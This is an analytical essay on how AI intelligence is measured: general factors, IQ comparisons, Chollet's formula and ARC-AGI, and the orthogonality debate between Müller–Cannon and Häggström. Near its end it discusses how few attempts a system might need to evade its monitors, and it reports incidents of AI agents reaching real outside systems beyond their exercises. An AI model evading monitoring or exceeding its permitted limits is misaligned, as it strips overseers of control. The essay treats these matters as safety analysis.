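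### Why models improve at everything together

The simplest explanation for the general factor is release date. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmark scores that span many years will correlate strongly. Krakauer tested this by comparing each model's score with the score expected from its release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but all the correlations remained positive, with an average of 0.71, so some models are better across the benchmarks than others of the same age.

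Models with higher general scores may simply be bigger. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's general score correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Most of the gain came below about ten billion parameters. Size accounted for roughly a quarter of the variance, and they lacked the information to test the effect of training data. Krakauer adds that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks; people who take psychologists' tests face no comparable pressure.

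A strong general factor can appear even when the abilities it covers don't improve one another. Big supermarkets, for example, stock more kinds of cheese, soap and tea than small ones, so a factor analysis of supermarkets would find a large general factor. That factor would mostly reflect floor space, and stocking more cheese doesn't widen a shop's range of soap. In language models, the general factor could likewise mostly reflect money, which buys computing power and training data for every ability at once.

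Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately because their customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claude's distinctive profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the heavy spending on specialized training data as somewhat better evidence.

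Epoch AI writes that in the contingent world "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". A machine that became excellent at AI research would not become persuasive as a side effect, but it might still become persuasive soon afterwards if it could train itself in persuasion faster than people could train it. So in the contingent world there is one less reason to expect general abilities to grow together, but many of them could still grow rapidly.

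### What an IQ score means for a machine

Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this shows human-level general intelligence. They argue that solving verbal and visual puzzles at best correlates with some wider ability in humans. Similarly, doctors measure the grip of elderly patients because a weak grip often accompanies poor health, but a strong grip in a robot arm is not evidence of good health.

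Preparation is another problem, because the same score can mean different things if one candidate is reasoning about an unfamiliar problem and another has seen thousands like it. Ilić and Gignac describe a harder challenge that Douglas Detterman proposed after IBM's computer Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests, and in the second stage the machine would have to rely on the programs it already had. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their own general factor represents intelligence or "achievement", meaning expertise that a model acquired from its training.

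Krakauer objects instead that most benchmarks forbid tools. Recent models normally work with search engines and programs that run code, and he compares testing them without these to testing a literate person without letting her write. When a model is tested with tools, the score measures the model and tools together. That may be awkward for a psychologist, but a safety evaluator wants to know what the combination can do, because people will have to control the combination.

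### A checklist of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory from psychology, which is based on decades of factor analysis. The theory places *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

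Hendrycks and his co-authors use the broad abilities and leave out *g*. They test ten, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, visual processing and speed, and weight them equally. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall, and GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60%. Both models' scores varied widely across the abilities, and GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

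This score fits the claim that machines will pass the human level better than *g* does, because its standard is fixed. A machine can be scored alone, and its result doesn't depend on which other machines take the test. The score's weakness is that it averages the abilities. A machine with full marks on nine abilities and none for long-term memory storage would score 90%, yet it could not learn a job, because it would forget each day's lessons. Publishing the score for each ability, as Hendrycks and his co-authors do, avoids this problem.

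The list of abilities also comes from the study of humans. Psychologists chose them because people differ in them and tests can detect the differences, not for their importance to designing AI systems or taking control of institutions. A machine could reach 100% and be mediocre at both of those tasks, as many well-educated adults are. The definition at least leaves the claims about growth and control to be settled by evidence.

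### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. They describe AI as "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities and can make errors that few people would make, even in areas where it excels. Giving such a system one score would require sorting all tasks into types, deciding how much each type counts, and combining the results. One scheme might give a system a score of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, might give a very different score. In their view, making humans the standard doesn't help, because it favours tasks that humans happen to be good at, such as spelling, which apes are bad at, over tasks that humans can't do, such as detecting electric fields in water.

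They conclude that neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant result on one kind of test shows whether a system has general intelligence.

Results from late 2026 look uneven in this way. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in October that models had reached 94% by September on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. He had predicted 32% by the end of the year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier and 72.6% on a test of using a computer. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In figures Anthropic published in November, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

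Different percentages alone prove little, since a student with 98% in arithmetic and 21% in calculus still fits a single scale. The models' results count against a single scale because they reverse the human order of difficulty. Far more people can do a typical freelance job than can solve a research-level problem in mathematics, but the models do better at the mathematics. However, the index compares the model with a different professional on each project, and hardly any individual could match all of them. A person with a single trade might well score below 41.3%.

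Epoch AI's test of models on its own work is closer to an ordinary job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes giving models tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marking the results by the standards Epoch AI applies to people. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard for employees on any task. When planning research, the models reused existing ideas and stuck with their first attempts.

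The index allows a more direct test, because models with equal scores should do about equally well at other things. Sometimes they do, as with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put level at the top in October. Both got about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are also roughly level on Epoch AI's index, but in the November trial GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The trial had few tasks, so some of this gap may be chance.

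Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Epoch AI's second component had already separated Claude models from OpenAI's in much the same way.

### In defence of one scale

A defender of a single scale can use arithmetic to answer the objection that the weights are arbitrary. Suppose two sets of ten benchmarks have none in common, and all twenty benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found. The covariance between the two totals is 10 × 10 × 0.73 = 73, and the variance of each total is 10 + 90 × 0.73 = 75.7. The totals therefore correlate at 73/75.7, or 0.96, so two researchers who chose entirely different benchmarks would rank the models almost identically. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right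 that there are endless ways to weight abilities, but most of them produce similar rankings as long as the abilities rise together.

This works for comparing language models with one another on the kinds of benchmark researchers now use, but not for comparing a model with a person, because the tests that are hard for people are often not the ones that are hard for models. The choice of weights can then determine whether the model or the person scores higher.

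Bostrom's definition of superintelligence still works despite this objection. A machine that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains would rank above them under any weighting that did not put nearly all the weight on the few exceptions. The objection is a bigger problem for the idea that AI passes the human level at a particular moment. AI may already have passed it under some reasonable weightings and may be years away under others, and more measurement would not settle which weighting is right.

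*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces the disagreement to two views of what intelligence is. Realists think it is one capacity that systems have to different degrees, while pluralists think it consists of many capacities that depend on their setting. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works in open desert but would fail in a forest. A realist can say that ants and people solve the same problem by different methods, but a pluralist denies that it is the same problem. Oldenburg and colleagues observe, however, that if every creature that copes with its surroundings is intelligent in its own way, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and people who study risk would do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system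 is.

Even a sound ranking of models doesn't show how far apart they are. Epoch AI fixed its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This second advance, of 24 points, was not necessarily larger than the first, of 20. The essay *General capability* compares the scale to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. In both cases, the statistical model determines the size of the steps. A curve that bends upwards on such a scale might be straight on another that ranked every model in the same order, so the curve alone can't show that intelligence is exploding.

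A single score can also miss the systems that matter most for safety. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. A low score would therefore not show that a model specialized in breaking into computers is safe.

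## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

A benchmark score measures what a system can do, but not how much practice it needed. If two students get full marks in the same Latin exam, one after a month of lessons and the other after six years, most teachers would call the first more intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet treats skill as the product of intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system turns its knowledge and experience into new skills.

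### Buying skill

Chollet objects to measuring skill because developers can give a system any amount of it at a task they know in advance. One way is to build in knowledge. For example, an engineer can work out how to solve a type of IQ question and write the method down as a program. The program then answers those questions, but the only intelligence involved was the engineer's.

The other way is to supply data. For example, a program could store a good move for each of billions of situations in a video game. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and make the same move. With enough data, it could beat anyone at that game and still be useless at every other game.

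Chollet saw a similar weakness in OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champion players found within days how to beat it reliably.

Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things instead. The same inference fails for Deep Blue. But Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people want a system for only one task.

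### The formula

In simplified form, Chollet's definition is:

$$I = \text{average over tasks of } \left[\, \omega\,\theta \times \frac{G}{P + E} \,\right]$$

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the tester places on it. *P* is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly counts. *E* is experience, the new and relevant information in each example, added up over training. A system that reaches the required skill only some of the time gets partial credit.

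*G*, generalization difficulty, measures how far the test goes beyond the training. Suppose a system has to label points on a line, and has seen that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both earlier points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. *G* is the share of a good solution that is still missing given the shortest program that fits the training examples and everything the system contained at the start.

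Suppose two systems reach equal skill at one task. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and each system starts with 100 of those bits, so *P* is 0.1. Let *G* be 0.5 and let ω and θ both be 1. The quick learner needs ten examples, each containing 40 bits it hasn't learned, so *E* is 400/1,000, or 0.4. The slow learner needs to see the same ten examples a million times each, for ten million viewings in all. It absorbs so little each time that nearly every viewing still contains about 40 bits it hasn't learned, so *E* is about 400,000.

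$$I_{\text{quick}} = \frac{0.5}{0.1 + 0.4} = 1 \qquad\qquad I_{\text{slow}} = \frac{0.5}{0.1 + 400{,}000} \approx 0.00000125$$

The quick learner scores about 800,000 times higher than the slow one, although both would get the same mark on a test of skill. Giving the quick learner the other 9,999,990 viewings would not lower its score, because they contain no new information. If the slow learner's ten million examples were all different, it would probably score even lower. After such thorough training, little in the test would be unfamiliar, so *G* would fall towards zero.

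Every score depends on which tasks the tester includes. Chollet thinks this is unavoidable and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person does well at running, swimming and basketball, but could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is specialized too. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of cities, but they are worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest possible rules. Chollet therefore recommends testing machines on tasks that people can learn.

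### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because it measures knowledge by Kolmogorov complexity. He instead designed a test meant to hold *P* and *E* steady. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new case. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. Everyone gets the same few examples, and the puzzles are supposed to require only knowledge that people have from birth, such as the ideas of an object, a small number, or one thing being inside another.

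The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to infer. They take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version.

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) consists of simple video games without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win, but they do not have to judge whether winning is worthwhile. The score for each level is the number of actions a typical successful human takes divided by the number the system takes, squared. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. In 2019, Chollet had suggested scoring test-takers by how much feedback they needed.

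The table combines early scores with the scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the lower of the two latest figures for ARC-AGI-3.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Early score | About 20% (2020 competition winner) | 24% (2025 competition winner) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) |
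| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% or 70.3%, depending on the setup |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original puzzles. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games is a weaker claim, because ten people tried each game and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

The two scores for GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-3 come from different ways of connecting the model to the games. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it keeps its earlier reasoning from move to move. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on the games despite having solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)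 reports that the score tripled when the model could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. The earlier score was therefore low partly because the model had lost its previous reasoning. By Chollet's definition, a model with memory and the same model without it are different systems, and people who use the model normally will be using the one with memory.

GPT-6 Astra needed less experience than people on ARC-AGI-3 but cost far more. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the model scored 99.9% in September when it could keep its reasoning. In another run with this setup, it used fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation had paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

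Smaller systems are catching up. Faisal reports that in the 2026 competition, where entries had to run offline, the winner scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and another team won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

### What a high score predicts

These results have made one argument about AGI out of date. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, considered the claim that AI systems already count as AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on performance but not under one based on acquiring skills. That evidence included the competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

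ARC Prize still does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and most jobs have neither. GPT-6.2 Astra's failure to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees supports ARC Prize's caution. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had established what a good score on his puzzles would predict, and he called his own hopes about this highly speculative. The next version of the test, planned for early 2027, will examine whether systems can come up with new ideas.

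### What counts as knowledge, and what as experience

Chollet thought it would generally be impractical to measure prior knowledge in full, and recommended comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. A language model trained on much of the internet starts with very different knowledge from a person who has never seen an ARC puzzle. In one test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. In its reasoning, the model still correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained plenty of ARC material. It believes that models now need to adapt less because they have been trained, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles.

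Chollet's complaint that skill can come from special preparation rather than intelligence also applies to his own benchmark. The foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the secret games differ from the public ones. That makes special preparation a less likely explanation of the recent scores, but people outside the companies cannot rule it out.

A leaderboard might even rank systems in the opposite order from Chollet's formula. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network trained from scratch for an hour and a half on the benchmark's own puzzles. GPT-6.2 scores more than twice as high, but it began with far more knowledge, so the formula could well rank the small network above it. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports a score of 13% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a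 neural network, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Its method does use prior knowledge, supplied by hand as programs that look for the basic kinds of pattern Chollet lists.

Efficiency also depends on which system we treat as the learner. If it is a company's training procedure, the internet text is experience and the finished model is a skill the procedure has produced. This choice helps predict what it will cost to train the next model. If the learner is the finished model, everything it absorbed from that text is prior knowledge, and experience begins when somebody gives it a new task. This choice helps predict what a model already in use might learn.

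On the second choice, learning within a prompt counts. Chollet's definition requires a system's internal state, but not necessarily its weights, to change in response to feedback. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that learns each game only through its context and its own files. It tries a few actions, then records which rules it has confirmed and which guesses it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, running for nine hours on one graphics card. Deleting the files may erase what the agent learned, but Chollet's formula does not penalize this, because it assumes for simplicity that a system starts afresh on every task.

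Search is different, because thinking longer about the same three examples brings in no new information. Chollet says one might also measure efficiency in computation, time and energy, but he leaves them out of his formula. ARC-AGI-3 likewise counts moves in the game but not the reasoning between them, although the foundation publishes costs beside the scores. Extra thinking can reduce how much experience a system needs and even how much it costs to run. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% for $38,000 on a low reasoning setting and 62.7% for $26,000 on the highest.

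Taken literally, the formula ignores how much computation a solution needs. A short program could play perfect chess by trying every continuation to the end of the game, although no computer could finish running it. A system that knows the rules therefore already has nearly the whole solution, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, and millions of practice games would add almost nothing to its measured experience. Chollet surely did not intend this, since he criticized OpenAI Five for needing so much practice. Counting a program's running time as well as its length, as Hernández-Orallo's test does, would reduce the problem.

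### A dangerous system that scores zero

Suppose a program already contains complete methods for breaking into power stations. On that task *P* is 1, and *G* is 0 because there is nothing left to find, so Chollet's formula gives the program a score of zero. A system that had learned the same methods from ten million examples would score close to zero. A new system that had no skills but could master most subjects from a single textbook would score very high. Chen objects to the same feature of the definition, saying that it makes children more intelligent than adults. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficiency in acquiring skills is all we intuitively mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of it.

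This is a serious fault for someone deciding whether to release the program tomorrow, because the more completely a system has a dangerous skill at the start, the lower it scores. That decision should rest on tests of capability. Chollet himself accepts measuring skill when the skill is what people need to know about, as it is here. He offered his definition as a target for research on flexible machines, and never as the only valid one.

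The definition is more useful for judging what a system might do next. An efficient learner could fail a test of dangerous skills and then learn the missing skill from a manual within days. Test results therefore go out of date sooner for systems that learn quickly.

The number of attempts a system needs also matters. A system that has to fail a thousand times before it learns to evade its monitors will almost certainly alert them, but one that needs only two attempts may not. Monitors who see only a system's actions cannot tell how long it thought, which is a good reason to count actions and ignore the reasoning between them.

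Dividing by prior knowledge makes less sense for safety. If two systems each learn to get past a new security system in ten attempts, the formula ranks the one that knew less beforehand as more intelligent, but both pose the same threat to the building's owner. A safety evaluator could leave *P* out and measure how much experience a system needs to gain a new skill, given everything it already knows. The ARC-AGI-3 score nearly does this for games. The evaluator would need to list the system's existing skills separately.

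## Intelligence that includes judging one's own goals

The ARC-AGI-3 games measure how well a player reaches a goal. People sometimes also ask whether a goal is worth having. A woman who has collected stamps for thirty years may wonder why she wants a complete collection. *Reflective intelligence* includes both skill at achieving one's final goals and the ability to assess and revise them. Müller and Cannon call this "general intelligence", but psychologists use that phrase for *g* and AI researchers use it for broad competence.

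If escaping human control required reflective intelligence, a machine that could escape might also be able to see that filling the world with paperclips is pointless, and stop. The concept is therefore important to anyone who hopes that very intelligent machines would be safe.

### Understanding a request and caring about it

Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated each other on the podcast *The Munk Debates* in February 2021. The motion described the pursuit of "true AI" as a major existential risk (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021), and Russell spoke for it. According to the Computing Community Consortium, he compared a machine with a fixed objective to King Midas, who wanted everything he touched to turn to gold and so lost his food and his family.

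Mitchell replied that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people really mean, even when their instructions are incomplete. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* recounts her example of a general-purpose machine that burns up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task. She said such a machine would lack common sense that even humans have, so calling its intelligence superhuman would be a mistake.

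Mitchell (2019) had earlier criticized one of Russell's examples in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*. Russell imagined a superintelligent climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of people. Mitchell objected that this machine is supposed to be far better than any human at social skills and general wisdom, yet has no common sense. In a later Munk debate she called this idea "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence", a phrase that *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* traces to Richard Loosemore, a critic of such scenarios.

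Mitchell is right about understanding. A machine that could outwit governments would have to predict what people believe and intend, so it would hardly misunderstand a request about the climate. But it might understand the request and not care about it, just as a swindler knows what his victims hope to get from their investments and doesn't care whether they get it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing for people. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell replied that the machine may well be aware of those problems, but they are "none of its concern" if its objective leaves them out.

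*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* concludes that the two speakers used "intelligent" to mean different things. Russell meant the capacity to influence the future flexibly in the service of many goals, while Mitchell meant something close to friendliness. Mitchell's usage is fairly ordinary, since many people would hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it pursued a rigid, short-sighted goal very effectively. But if that corporation were polluting a river, the people living nearby would have just as much reason to worry whether or not it counted as intelligent.

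Loosemore goes further than Mitchell. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* discusses a "maverick nanny", a machine that is supposed to make people happy and puts them on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argues that such machines are logically incoherent, and that a real one would probably detect the incoherence and modify itself to be more stable and safer. The nanny's behavior certainly conflicts with what its programmers meant, but that conflict is inside the machine only if doing what they meant is one of its goals. If its goal is simply to raise dopamine levels, it has no internal conflict to correct.

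A machine's understanding could still help its developers. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* explains that early writers on AI safety expected a machine to learn so fast that people would have to set its goals before it understood anything. Neural networks have learned more gradually, so developers can pause the training of a language model that already has some grasp of human values and use a limited set of human judgements to steer it towards them. This works surprisingly well because the model already has most of the relevant concepts. The method depends on developers pausing after the machine has learned what people value but before it can resist correction. Even then, its goals may change as it learns more.

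### Do values come with intelligence?

Mitchell also makes an argument that does not depend on the definition of "intelligent". She thinks that nobody could build the kind of machine Russell fears, because intelligence and values are parts of one system. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she criticizes the assumption that a "pure intelligence" could exist without emotions or a body. She points out that the parts of the brain that control thinking are richly connected to those that control sensing and movement. People also seem to understand many abstract ideas through physical ones, as when they speak of falling behind with their work. She says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that pure rationality could be separated from the emotions and cultural biases that shape human objectives.

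In a 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Mitchell infers that people could not easily insert goals into a generally intelligent machine, and that its goals would have to develop through its own social and cultural upbringing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a similar view from biology. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, and the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic.

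This is good evidence about people and animals but much weaker evidence about machines. No study of singers would suggest that a voice could be produced without lungs, but a loudspeaker can produce one. Mitchell acknowledged in 2019 that she could not prove her view. The biological argument is also less reassuring than it seems. If a machine's intelligence were inseparable from what it needs to survive and flourish, it might mainly value electricity and computer chips.

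A narrower claim is that intelligence improves moral reasoning in particular. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, discusses Peter Railton's hypothesis that a mind learns to respond to moral considerations and to other features of its surroundings together, so that removing one ability would damage the other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. In a summary of the Dung paper, Dung adds the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany.

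These observations support a tendency, which is all Railton claims. The people observed had human feelings and mostly grew up among other people, so it is hard to tell how much their intelligence contributed. A few eminent scientists did support the Nazis, so even great intelligence does not guarantee good goals in humans.

### The foot soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon explain what a purely instrumental intelligence would lack by comparing a foot soldier with a general. The foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem remains much the same throughout the battle. Changes on the battlefield alter what is relevant for the general, so she has to keep working out what the problem is, and she may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

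An adult playing chess with a small child may similarly realize that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. She may even stop playing to attend to something more important. Müller and Cannon use *frame* to mean the limits within which someone considers a problem. The soldier works within one frame, while the general and the adult can move between frames.

Both examples show intelligence, but neither is a clear case of revising a final goal. The general wants to win the war before and after she retreats, and changes only her means. The adult presumably cared about the child's happiness before she sat down at the board. Both saw that an instrumental goal no longer served what they wanted, which an agent with great instrumental intelligence would also notice.

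### The argument with subscripts

With these two notions in hand, Müller and Cannon mark each use of "intelligence" in the standard argument for AI risk with a subscript. Here *r* stands for reflective and *i* for instrumental:

1. People may realistically build superintelligentᵣ AI, and it would be out of their control.
2. Any level of intelligenceᵢ can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

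Müller and Cannon accept both premises in this form. The first uses Bostrom's broad definition of superintelligence, which covers thinking about goals along with nearly everything else people do, and the second uses his narrower one. But the conclusion does not follow, because the two premises use the term in different senses.

Müller and Cannon argue that even if reflective intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would carry over only to the instrumental part of the machine's mind. A machine might be able to use its planning skills for any goal and still have another ability that leads it to reject some goals.

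The argument is valid only if it uses "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. Müller and Cannon think that if both premises are about reflective intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes implausible. Someone brought up to value only counting grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine superior to people in every way could not do the same.

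If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that people would lose control. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far better than people at finding ways to win, but it is no threat because it considers nothing beyond the board. To make such a program dangerous, writers have to imagine it considering more than its game. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a chess computer that realizes it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and worse if somebody switched it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can see all this would not also see that reflecting on its goals is relevant. They think it is arbitrary to assume that its reasoning would stop before that point.

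But there is a principled reason for it to stop there. A machine that ranks its options by how many chess games it will win has a reason to think about electricity, which affects that number, but it usually has no such reason to ask whether chess matters.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes incidents in 2026 in which AI agents went beyond simulated exercises into real outside systems, apparently only to complete the exercises. The incidents show that a system can exceed the limits its developers intended without questioning its task, but not that a far more capable machine would do the same. One of the models stopped when it realized that its target was real, so finishing the exercise may not have been its only goal.

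### What could a Go player think?

To illustrate the supposed arbitrariness, Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. They list fourteen thoughts it might have and suggest that the standard argument allows only four.

| Open to the machine | Closed to the machine |
|---|---|
| I could win by robbing a bank and bribing my opponent. | It is more honourable to win by playing well than by bribery. |
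| If somebody turns me off, I cannot win. | I am responsible for what I do. |
| Dominating the world would help me achieve my goals. | Dominating the world would mean suppressing people, and perhaps suffering and violated rights. |
| I should kill everyone, because that would make winning more likely. | Other things being equal, killing everyone has negative utility. |
| | Other things being equal, it is better to keep promises. |
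| | Stabbing my opponent would hurt her, so, other things being equal, I should not do it. |
| | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |
| | Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. |
| | Some goals are better than others. |
| | The most overall utility is better than the least. |

Several thoughts in the second column would be useful to a machine that only wanted to win. If it planned to dominate the world, it would need to know that suppressing people makes them suffer, because people who suffer may fight back. It would keep promises whenever it needed people to trust it. It would also prefer consistent goals, since an agent with inconsistent ones may undo its own work.

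The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote the fullest reply to the argument, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a machine. In the weak sense, the machine can consider whether the thought is true. In the strong sense, it can also come to accept it. A superintelligent machine can consider anything that people can, so all fourteen thoughts are accessible to it in the weak sense.

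Strong accessibility is different because intelligence also helps a mind reject falsehoods. A very intelligent machine is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström argues that the Go player could fail to accept the moral thoughts for the same reason. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone has no negative utility when the number of wins stays the same. The machine understands the claim that killing everyone has negative utility and correctly judges it to be false.

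In an online discussion of their paper, Müller and Cannon gave a different account of the last thought on the list. By "utility" they meant pleasure and the absence of pain, as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham did. They wrote that nobody has to agree that a world with more pleasure is better, but that the orthogonality thesis, as they interpreted it, implies that the machine cannot even consider the idea.

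That interpretation is too strong, because Bostrom's thesis concerns which final goals an agent can have, not which ideas it can consider. Dung notes that a superintelligent machine might give the best answers to the question of what it ought to do, and might write excellent papers on ethics, without any motive to act on them. Under Bentham's meaning rather than Häggström's, the machine can accept that killing everyone reduces pleasure and still prefer to win at Go.

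### Judging a new goal by the present one

Why would such a machine not change its goal? Müller and Cannon consider four possible answers, and think that all of them conflict with the fact that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström takes the four in turn:

- *The machine is unable to reflect on its goals.* He rejects this, because the definition of superintelligence implies that it can.
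- *It is able to reflect but would not.* He thinks it would reflect constantly on its instrumental goals and sometimes on its final ones. How often it would question its final goals is an open question, and may depend on its design.
- *It would reflect but never revise its final goals.* He thinks this is nearly right, apart from some special situations.
- *It would revise its goals but not act on the new ones.* He rejects this, because in AI a machine's goals are whatever it acts to achieve.

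Häggström's reason for the third answer is that an agent has to judge a new goal by some standard. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It has not yet changed its goal, so it asks which choice would produce more paperclips. If *U* is the number of paperclips and *V* measures the health of ecosystems, the machine will switch only if

$$E[\,U \mid \text{switch to } V\,] > E[\,U \mid \text{keep } U\,]$$

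A machine built to make paperclips would compare keeping its goal with changing it by how many paperclips each would produce. It would make fewer if it cared about ecosystems, so it normally keeps its goal.

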